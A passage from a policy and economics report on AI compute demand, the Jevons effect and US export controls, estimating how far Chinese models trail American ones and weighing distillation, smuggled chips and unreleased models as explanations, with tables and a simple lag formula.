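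The elasticity of 1.11 measures how buyers choose between suppliers, not how much AI they use in total, so it does not by itself show a Jevons effect, even though it is slightly above 1. Suppose two suppliers sell 100 tokens each, and one of them cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 tokens. If nine of those come from the other supplier, total sales rise from 200 to 202. The average price falls by about 5 percent and total use rises by 1 percent, so the market-wide elasticity is only about 0.2.

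Demirer and colleagues therefore read their result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper suppliers automatically, which makes users seem more sensitive to price than they are. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, and it covers only developers who buy through one marketplace. It does not settle the long-run effect, because companies may take years to decide what to use AI for.

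Older estimates of the elasticity of demand for rented computing fall both above and below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency, collects several. One study put the elasticity for Amazon's rented computers at 1.2 in 2013, when the business was young. More recent studies of cloud computing give averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and about 0.5 in another setting. The decline would fit Barnett's account of a maturing market, but the studies used different methods and none measures demand for AI chips separately.

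Simulations give higher numbers. Zhang and Zhang's simulation gives an elasticity of 1.42 after a 50 percent price cut, because it assumes that developers respond to cheaper tokens by building more demanding products. For example, an AI agent might reason for longer, read more documents or call more tools to finish the same task. This mechanism is realistic, and short-run measurements would mostly miss it because developers need time to redesign their products. But the figure of 1.42 depends on the assumed strength of developers' response.

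*The Inference Economy* (Niankara, 2026) shows the limits of such evidence. The paper simulates 100,000 observations of software developers, with a Jevons effect among the relationships it studies, and then recovers the numbers used in the simulation. This is a useful check on the statistical method, but it provides no information about real developers.

The table shows what each estimate would imply if it described the whole market for AI.

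| Source | Type of evidence | Elasticity | Compute used after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's rented computers, 2013 | Measured | 1.2 | up 15% |
| Recent cloud computing, groups of machines | Measured | 0.63 to 0.94 | down 4% to 23% |
| Recent cloud computing, another setting | Measured | about 0.5 | down 29% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Measured, between suppliers | 1.11 | up less than 8%, since the market-wide figure is lower |
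| Zhang and Zhang | Simulated | 1.42 | up 34% |

Over days or months, the measurements give little support to Nadella's view. But he and Barnett predicted that people will find new uses for cheap AI over several years, and none of the measurements tracks buyers for long enough to test that.

### Prices, token volumes and shortages

The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen sharply. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model at least as good, cost $0.10, a 600-fold drop according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell even faster, by about 1,000-fold in two years.

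Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens for input and moved between about $2 and $4 for output. Customers switched to better models as they appeared instead of saving money on the old ones. So spending grew about as fast as the number of tokens, and OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens that year. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose figures Demirer and colleagues cite, estimated that businesses were spending $8.4 billion on direct access to models by the middle of 2025, up from $3.5 billion about six months earlier. In June 2026 Fortune reported that companies' AI spending was still increasing as tokens became cheaper.

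Demand for better models varies by task. In late 2025 OpenRouter's customers used much stronger models for programming than for translation. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation. At least 90 percent of all tokens came from models well below the best available. Translation may already be close to the saturation that Barnett describes, but programming still benefits from better models, and it accounted for nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter. The elasticity of demand for AI as a whole will depend on which kind of use grows.

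By mid-2026 the companies that sell computing power were reporting a shortage. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company was still "supply constrained". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said chips for rent in the cloud had sold out. All three had an interest in making demand sound strong, but Azhar and Petrovic also report that Microsoft and Anthropic lost revenue because of a shortage of compute.

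In a worldwide shortage, everyone faces a limited supply of chips, like a country under export controls, at least until manufacturers can build more factories. If demand is elastic, efficiency gains during the shortage raise the price of chips more than the number in use. The rental price of an older chip is a good way to check for this effect. The chip doesn't get faster, and its rent normally falls as better ones arrive, so a rising rent means that people have found more valuable work for it or that chips have become scarcer.

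Model prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Tunguz reports that the price of Google's flagship Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12. Scarce chips may have contributed to these increases, but the new models were also more capable, so customers might have paid more for them even if chips had been plentiful.

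### Why rising spending does not prove a Jevons effect

Barnett's main evidence is that methods became much more efficient while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. He says this contradicts the idea that efficiency reduces spending. It does show that spending doesn't always fall when methods improve, but spending could have risen for other reasons, and could have risen even more if methods had not improved.

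The table describes two imaginary markets in which efficiency doubles while other causes, such as new users or optimistic investors, also increase demand.

| | Elastic market | Inelastic market |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of efficiency on compute | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| Effect of everything else | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Total change in compute | 2.12 times | 2.12 times |

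In both markets, efficiency doubled and compute use slightly more than doubled. But efficiency increased chip use in one market and kept it lower than it would otherwise have been in the other. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from total spending. They need price changes unrelated to demand, which is why Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers of the same model.

Jevons's Scottish figures have the same weakness. If efficiency alone had caused coal use to rise tenfold after the coal needed per ton of iron fell to a third, the elasticity would have been about 3.1. But railways, steamships and a growing population were also increasing demand for iron, so the true elasticity was probably much lower. In Barnett's history of computers, spending also fell after 2000 partly because a stock market bubble had burst, so the decline is uncertain evidence that demand had become inelastic.

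Causation can also run the other way, because labs with more compute can run more experiments, some of which lead to better methods. Spending and efficiency would then rise together even if efficiency had no effect on demand.

### Total demand and relative compute

Even a large and proven Jevons effect would not determine who gets the additional chips. Suppose that efficiency doubles, the elasticity is 1.5 and manufacturers can meet the demand. The combined compute of the labs with 80 and 10 units then rises by 41 percent, from 90 units to 127. The ratio between the two labs depends on how many of the additional 37 units each one gets.

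| Who gets the additional compute | Large lab | Small lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in proportion to what they have | 113 | 14 | 8 to 1 |
| Only the large lab | 117 | 10 | 12 to 1 |
| Only the small lab | 80 | 47 | 1.7 to 1 |

Chipmakers' total sales grow equally in all three cases. Export controls are meant to reserve that growth for the large lab, but smuggling, computers rented abroad and Chinese-made chips move some of it to the small one. Nvidia's revenue could therefore reach a record in a year when the American lead in compute shrank, particularly if high chip prices encouraged Chinese manufacturers to expand.

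Falling demand could leave the ratio of the two labs' compute unchanged or reduce it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the large lab would cut its compute from 80 units to 57. If the small lab made the same percentage cut, the ratio would stay at 8 to 1. But if the controls had been keeping the small lab well below the amount it wanted, it would keep all 10 of its units, and the ratio would fall to 5.7 to 1.

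Rising demand can also hurt a small lab that faces no export controls. If the world's chip supply is fixed and the elasticity is 1.5, doubling efficiency raises chip prices by 26 percent. A lab with a fixed budget can then buy about 21 percent fewer chips, and richer labs buy the rest. This matters for DeepSeek, which Liang has reportedly said is short of money as well as chips.

Jevons distinguished total consumption from relative advantage. He wrote that British industry depended on having cheaper fuel than its competitors, and that it could not keep that advantage through inventions equally open to them. He even expected foreign manufacturers to adopt such inventions more readily than British manufacturers, whom he considered too attached to custom and routine.

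## How far Chinese models trail and what explains the gap

Azhar and Petrovic estimated in May 2026 that China had one-eighth of America's AI compute, yet its models were only six to eight months behind. They thought this did not fit the view that relative compute decides who leads in AI. On that view, a country with far fewer chips should have weaker models, and a larger shortage should put it further behind. They credited Chinese efficiency for the short lag. Testing that explanation requires an estimate of the shortage, an estimate of the lag and a way to convert one into the other.

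### How much less compute China has

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China's share was about 10 percent, so the United States acquired seven to eight times as much. China had 18 percent of the chips, which means its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

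Azhar and Petrovic estimate a similar ratio, rising from 3 to 1 in 2023 to nearly 8 to 1 by early 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use. It forecasts a ratio of 7 to 1 in 2027 if Washington lets those firms rent from American cloud companies. If Washington instead cracks down on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the forecast is 12 to 1.

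These ratios compare countries, but individual labs train the models. Five companies hold most of America's training compute, while China's is spread across many. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. A leading American lab could therefore easily have 20 times as much compute as a typical Chinese one.

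### How far behind the models are

A capability lag of seven months means that the best Chinese model performs like the best American model of seven months ago. Epoch AI measures the lag on an index that combines many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests (CAISI, 2026) and published another round in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

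| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4-Pro and American models | About 2 months |
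| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |

CAISI borrows its method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. V4-Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

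DeepSeek's estimate of the gap is much shorter than CAISI's because the two used different benchmarks. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 97 percent to 100, but it trailed by 44 percent to 78 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has not published. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules, so it has a stake in the result, as DeepSeek does.

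Azhar and Petrovic's essay puts the gap at six to eight months, citing CAISI's figure of eight months and DeepSeek's claim of three to six rather than a separate measurement.

Easy tests also explain why some reports found almost no gap, because the difference between two percentage scores shrinks as both approach 100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the report's figure at 2.7 percent.

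The strongest case for parity came in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 beat the newest American models in a test of building web interfaces, a result Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

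K3 looked weaker in tests that Moonshot had not chosen. The British and American government institutes found it "significantly below" the best models at offensive hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He thought the lag was shorter in months than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

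Epoch AI's figures support him. It estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail the leading models by four months, or 8 points on its index. From late 2024 the leading models had gained 14 points a year, a pace at which 8 points would take seven months. If 8 points now takes only four months, the leading models must have been improving by about 24 points a year. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in points stays the same or grows.

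### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. L years ago, the leader had 1/G^L of what it has now. The follower has 1/R of what the leader has now. The two amounts are equal when G^L = R, so

L = ln R / ln G

Suppose the leader has eight times the follower's computing power, and the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year. If methods do not change, the follower lags by ln 8 / ln 4 years, or 18 months. If shared methods also become three times as efficient each year, the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the lag falls to ln 8 / ln 12 years, or 10 months. The follower still has an eighth of the leader's effective compute, but the lag is shorter because the leader passed through that level more recently.

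Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Estimates of efficiency growth vary more, so the table shows the predicted lag in months at RAND's threefold rate, Amodei's fourfold rate and Epoch AI's tenfold rate.

| Compute ratio | Chips only | With threefold efficiency growth | With fourfold | With tenfold |
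|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 to 1 | 21 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 12 to 1 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| 20 to 1 | 30 | 16 | 14 | 10 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, an eightfold shortage of chips should produce a lag of seven months, which matches Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. If it grows threefold, the lag should be eleven months, and something else must explain why the actual lag is four months shorter.

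The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Both sides use the same share of their compute to develop models. If Chinese labs spend more of theirs on serving users, the ratio that matters is higher and the predicted lag is longer.
- Both sides get new methods at the same time. At threefold growth, a six-month delay in reaching Chinese labs would raise the predicted lag from 11 months to 14.
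- A method multiplies compute equally at every scale. Methods that work best in large training runs would lengthen the lag.
- American compute grows at the world rate. It has probably grown slightly faster, since the American share has been rising, and that would shorten the lag a little.

Azhar and Petrovic think the ratio rose from 3 to 8 between 2023 and early 2026. If so, the predicted lag at threefold growth rose from about 6 months to 11, but the measured lag shows no such increase. Either Chinese labs found something American labs lacked, worth about 2.7 times as much compute, or the ratio did not rise that much. Epoch AI leaned toward the second explanation in April 2026, with a "weak" guess that the overall compute gap had hardly changed.

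### Do Chinese labs get four to seven times more from each chip?

Azhar and Petrovic's four- to sevenfold figure leaves out the progress in methods that all labs share. Turning the lag formula around allows for it. A follower that is L years behind has effective compute equal to 1/G^L of the leader's. If it has only 1/R of the leader's chips, its advantage per chip is

advantage = R / G^L

The next table applies this to a ratio of 8, with chips growing 3.3-fold a year. A value of 1 means Chinese labs get as much from each chip as American labs do.

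| Yearly growth in shared efficiency | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Threefold | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Fourfold | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The top row, which leaves out shared progress, comes close to Azhar and Petrovic's range. Including shared progress and using Azhar and Petrovic's own lag of six to eight months reduces the advantage to between 0.8 and 2.5. Most of the four- to sevenfold figure is therefore progress that American labs also made.

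That conclusion weakens if the true ratio is higher. A ratio of 20 multiplies every entry by 2.5, so the threefold row gives 4.3 to 6.4 for a lag of six to eight months, back within Azhar and Petrovic's range. Such a ratio is worth considering because China divides its compute among more labs, and because Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese labs had as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American labs had in mid-2023. Two and a half years of growth at 3.3-fold a year is a factor of 20.

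Neither reason is decisive. Chinese labs learn from one another's published experiments, so each lab benefits from more computing power than its own chips provide. The ratio in the training comparison is 20 only if American companies still use nearly all their compute for training, as they did in 2023. If they now use half of it to serve users, as Azhar and Petrovic assume for China, the ratio is about 10.

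Prices offer some independent evidence. Azhar and Petrovic report that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 costs 11 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token. But CAISI rates Opus 4.6 about 200 points higher, so part of the price difference may reflect a better model. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above.

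CAISI used a list price four times as high as the one Azhar and Petrovic quote. At the lower price, V4-Pro would cost roughly a third to an eighth as much as the American model, if the discount also applied to text DeepSeek had already stored. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which price reflects DeepSeek's costs. Prices also include profit margins, which a company may keep small to win customers.

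Most of these figures are consistent with either a moderate Chinese advantage, perhaps around twofold, or no advantage. If there is an advantage, it might not come from better methods.

### Training on the outputs of stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders have no stronger model to copy. It is therefore a more plausible explanation for a short lag than published methods, which leaders can also use.

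Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. Part of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of R1. This raised their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by as much as multiplying their pretraining compute several times would have. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the equivalent increase in compute was a hundredfold or more. Epoch AI thinks such figures overstate the gain in general ability because they come from narrow tests. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation among other techniques, beat comparable models despite being trained on one-sixth as much text.

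Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to another model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and according to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

The method has limits, as the scores of the models trained on R1's outputs show.

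| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Much smaller models retained mathematical skill better than scientific knowledge. If a lab distills heavily, its models may therefore score well on popular benchmarks and worse on unfamiliar tasks. CAISI found this pattern in V4-Pro, and the two institutes found it in Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains K3's weakness at hacking. Choosing training data with benchmarks in mind would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not prove distillation.

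In the formula, a gain of D that only the follower gets divides the compute ratio:

L = ln (R / D) / ln G

With a ratio of 8 and threefold efficiency growth, a twofold gain from distillation shortens the predicted lag from 11 months to 7, and a threefold gain shortens it to 5. Distillation could therefore explain the whole difference between the predicted and measured lags. Epoch AI doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and distillation alone cannot put a lab in the lead. Reasoning models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, and a lab has to supply the chips for that.

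### Chips that the ratio may miss

Chinese labs may also have more compute than official figures suggest. They have rented American chips in data centers abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. Restricted chips have also reached China itself, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that these include more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. For comparison, Anthropic had signed agreements for more than 10 gigawatts of capacity by spring 2026, much of it for future use.

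The estimate rests partly on mismatches between countries' trade statistics. Those mismatches are real, but the trade category includes ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis, which published the article, sells a more detailed version of its data. The exact quantity is uncertain, but the channel was almost certainly large.

If China had 50 percent more compute than an estimate of 8 to 1 assumes, the ratio would be 5.3 to 1, and the predicted lag at threefold efficiency growth would fall from 11 months to 9. This correction does not apply to every estimate. Rhodium Group, for example, already counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Its two forecasts for 2027 imply that those firms would have about 40 percent less compute under strict enforcement than under a permissive policy. According to the formula, that would add two to three months to the lag.

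This explanation complicates both arguments. It supports the substitution argument's claim that controls leak. But if Chinese labs kept up because they obtained American chips, better methods were not replacing those chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that domestic chips have never been predominant among the leading Chinese developers.

### Models that nobody outside can test

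The measured lag could also be too short, because outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many models they have not released.

Suppose American labs release models five months after finishing them and Chinese labs two months after. A measured lag of seven months would then mean a true lag of ten, close to what the formula predicts at threefold or fourfold efficiency growth. This would explain the record without assuming that Chinese labs are unusually efficient. The delays are only illustrative, since labs rarely disclose when they finished a model. Tang also had reasons to stress the gap, as the head of science at a company that needs investment and chips.

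Unreleased models may matter most for export controls, because a lab can use them for its own research long before customers see them. Distillation does not help a follower match these models, because it requires access to their outputs.

### The autumn of 2026 as a partial test

Two of these sources of help came under pressure in November 2026, when the American rule on rented computing took effect and American companies were getting better at stopping distillation. The clearest account of the effects is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

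Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. It still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, it released the much smaller GLM-5.4.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If that is because a training run of the same size would take twice as long, overseas chips must supply about half of Moonshot's training compute. A longer interval also increases the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the American leaders on release day as the last one was. A lab that is L months behind on release day and releases a model every T months is on average L + T/2 months behind, so going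 from six months to twelve adds three months.

DeepSeek limited its free service. Users reported daily caps and shorter maximum inputs, and the company cut off long conversations, which take the most computing (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). These limits are good evidence that DeepSeek was short of compute for serving users, but much weaker evidence that it was short of compute for training. Growth in users could also have led to the same caps without any new rule.

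The rule quickly disrupted the supply of chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. But existing data centers had 90 days to get a license, and a large model takes months to train, so any effect on the quality of Chinese models would barely show before 2027.

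These events cannot yet separate the effect of chips from the effect of distillation. In the formula, the predicted lag depends on R / D, the compute ratio divided by the gain from distillation, so a safeguard that removes a threefold gain has the same effect as a rule that removes two-thirds of a lab's chips. Both pressures also fell on the same few companies within the same months. Z.ai was already late when the rule had barely begun, which suggests that limits on distillation caused the first part of its delay. But this evidence comes from a single unnamed source, and a Chinese company may find it more convenient to blame American restrictions than its own engineering.

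A better test would compare labs that depend to different degrees on renting compute abroad and on distillation. If labs that rent heavily abroad fell behind while labs with enough chips at home kept pace, compute would be the likelier cause. If all the labs slowed down in proportion to how much they had distilled, the safeguards against distillation would be the likelier cause. Outsiders would need to know how much each lab rents and distills, but none of the companies publishes this.

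### What became of the predictions of early 2025

Several people on each side of the dispute made forecasts that can now be checked. Amodei called the near tie between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 a temporary crossover. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was about 3 points behind o1 in January 2025. By the end of the year, leading Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The gap had widened, as Amodei expected, to roughly three times its January size. Kimi K3 then narrowed it again on many tests, so his forecast held up better for 2025 than for 2026.

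RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, while the United States kept its lead in total compute. The United States did keep that lead, but Chinese models had not caught up on Epoch AI's index, where every leading model was still American. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future predicted that China would be a close second and might lead at times or in some sectors, which describes 2026 well.

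In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim expected export controls to have little immediate effect on models trained with around 20,000 chips. He thought a chip shortage might appear when large numbers of Chinese users wanted to run the models, and that the gap could widen once training needed millions of chips. DeepSeek's usage caps are consistent with the predicted shortage for running models, but whether training needs will widen the gap is still unknown.

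| Prediction | Made by | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient methods would reduce demand for chips | Investors who sold Nvidia's shares | Wrong so far |
| Cheaper AI would lead to far more use | Nadella | Right, though efficiency may not be the main cause |
| R1's near tie with o1 was temporary | Amodei | Right for 2025, less clear for 2026 |
| Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 | RAND | Wrong on broad measures |
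| A shortage might appear first in serving users | Heim | Largely right |
| Controls would not keep China far behind | Brookings | Right so far, if several months is not far |
| China would combine efficient methods with leading chips of its own | Brookings | Half fulfilled, since the chips still trail |

The last prediction had no date, so it may still come true. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which came out in March 2026, roughly matches Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, about a tenth as many chips as Nvidia shipped in 2025. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, counting both the quality and the number of chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because export controls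 also limit its access to what it needs to make more chips.

Jensen Huang's warning that controls would encourage Chinese alternatives is harder to assess. Huawei's chips did improve, and experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) think the latest restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. But Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology anyway, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have advanced if Chinese labs had been free to buy from Nvidia.

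## What each argument implies for the aims of export controls

Whether a Chinese lag of several months counts as a success depends on what the controls are for. Defenders of the controls have given three aims: to keep China from having a particular capability, to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones, and to limit how widely China can use the models it has. Better methods affect these aims differently, so the controls can fail at one and still serve another.

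### Denying a particular capability

The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it aims to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance, for instance in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, hoped that export controls would "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

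The access effect works against this aim, so the controls can only cause a delay. The lag formula, ln R / ln G, gives the delay in years, where R is the factor by which the controls reduce a lab's chips and G is the factor by which the lab's effective compute grows each year. If a lab gets no new chips but learns every new method, its effective compute grows only through efficiency. If the controls leave that lab with a tenth of the chips, the delay is 25 months when efficiency grows threefold a year, 20 months when it grows fourfold and 12 months when it grows tenfold. If they leave it with half, the delay is between four and eight months at the same growth rates. Harsher controls lengthen the delay, but it still ends as long as methods keep improving.

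Publishing model weights can shorten the delay that export controls create, since open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four months in 2026. The delay is probably longer for some dangerous skills, since the open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the best models at hacking.

Some capabilities need so little compute that chip controls hardly matter. Pilz and colleagues cite the protein predictor AlphaFold, which took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, and warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A single server with eight H800s, running as fast as they did when DeepSeek trained V3, could do that many operations in 11 hours.

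Supporters and critics of the controls largely agree that denial is temporary. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, predicted that models at the level of the original GPT-4 would spread "by default" and that governments would have to rely on defenses against their misuse. Among the critics, The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that American policy has "undoubtedly bought time".

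### Using the delay

A delay is worth little if nobody uses it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". Heim and Pilz add that governments may reasonably lengthen it by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. The recommendations for this period are mostly about the leading developers, because they will usually discover a dangerous capability first:

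- Governments should require those developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find.
- Developers should use their stronger models for defense, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments may have to pay for this work, since companies might not do it on their own.
- Governments should restrict the other things an attacker needs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, helps even when the knowledge of how to make a pathogen is widely available.
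- Developers should give responsible researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing the weights.
- Where attack is much easier than defense, as it may be in biology, governments should prepare ways to stop the capability from spreading at all. A joint pause by developers is one option, but it works only while few of them have the capability.

This program protects against criminals and small groups better than it protects against China, the country the controls target. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to be largest over individuals and much smaller over a well-funded state. DNA screening does little to stop a government that has its own laboratories. The delay still helps the rest of the world prepare for a capability.

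### Keeping a lead at the frontier

Many defenders of the controls care more about who has the best models than about any fixed level of capability. In a 2026 paper that sets out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise says that the controls are meant to limit China's combined training resources, and that one impressive Chinese model does not show they have failed.

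Efficiency gains that both sides share shorten the lead, measured in months, but leave relative compute unchanged. They defeat the aim of permanent denial, but the controls can still preserve a lead. The value of the controls then depends on how much a lead of several months is worth.

A Rhodium Group note of December 2, 2026, describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Labs already use models to write code and tune chips. In the full version, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium considers not yet possible but perhaps near. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think this could give the leader a decisive advantage, and that the United States has only months to use its lead in compute. Jensen Huang and his allies see it as another step in ordinary progress. They argue that tighter controls would speed up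 China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones.

Huang had resigned in November at the request of Nvidia's board, which brought him back on November 23. Occhino (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* that three House committees and the Senate Banking Committee would question him on subjects including export controls.

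### When a short lead becomes a lasting one

An example shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose two labs build the same series of models and one is seven months behind. If progress is ordinary and each generation takes six months, the leader is always one or two generations ahead. If each generation instead helps build the next, the first might take six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and the fourth three weeks. The leader then finishes four generations in a little over 11 months, when the follower has been working for just over four months and has not finished its first.

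Yet the follower still finishes the fourth generation seven months after the leader. If progress then slows because experiments take time or chips run short, the follower returns to roughly its earlier position relative to the leader. The leader's advantage becomes permanent only if the acceleration continues or the leader uses those seven months to do something the follower cannot undo.

Defenders of the controls have said less about what a country would do with a brief lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the common assumption that whoever first builds human-level AI "wins" by using it for strategic gain. A country might use a brief advantage to break into its rival's computer systems or design better weapons, but turning either into lasting power takes physical resources and political decisions as well as capable models. Still, a seven-month lead is worth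 more if it spans four generations of models rather than one.

The expected speed also affects which controls could help. The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that developing a new generation of chips and delivering it to users takes two to three years. If the decisive period is only months away, limits on future chip sales will come too late, and China will keep the chips it already has. But a supplier of rented computing can cut off a customer, so the November 2026 rule on rented computing fits Anthropic's view of the timing much better than most earlier controls.

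### A lead that pays for caution

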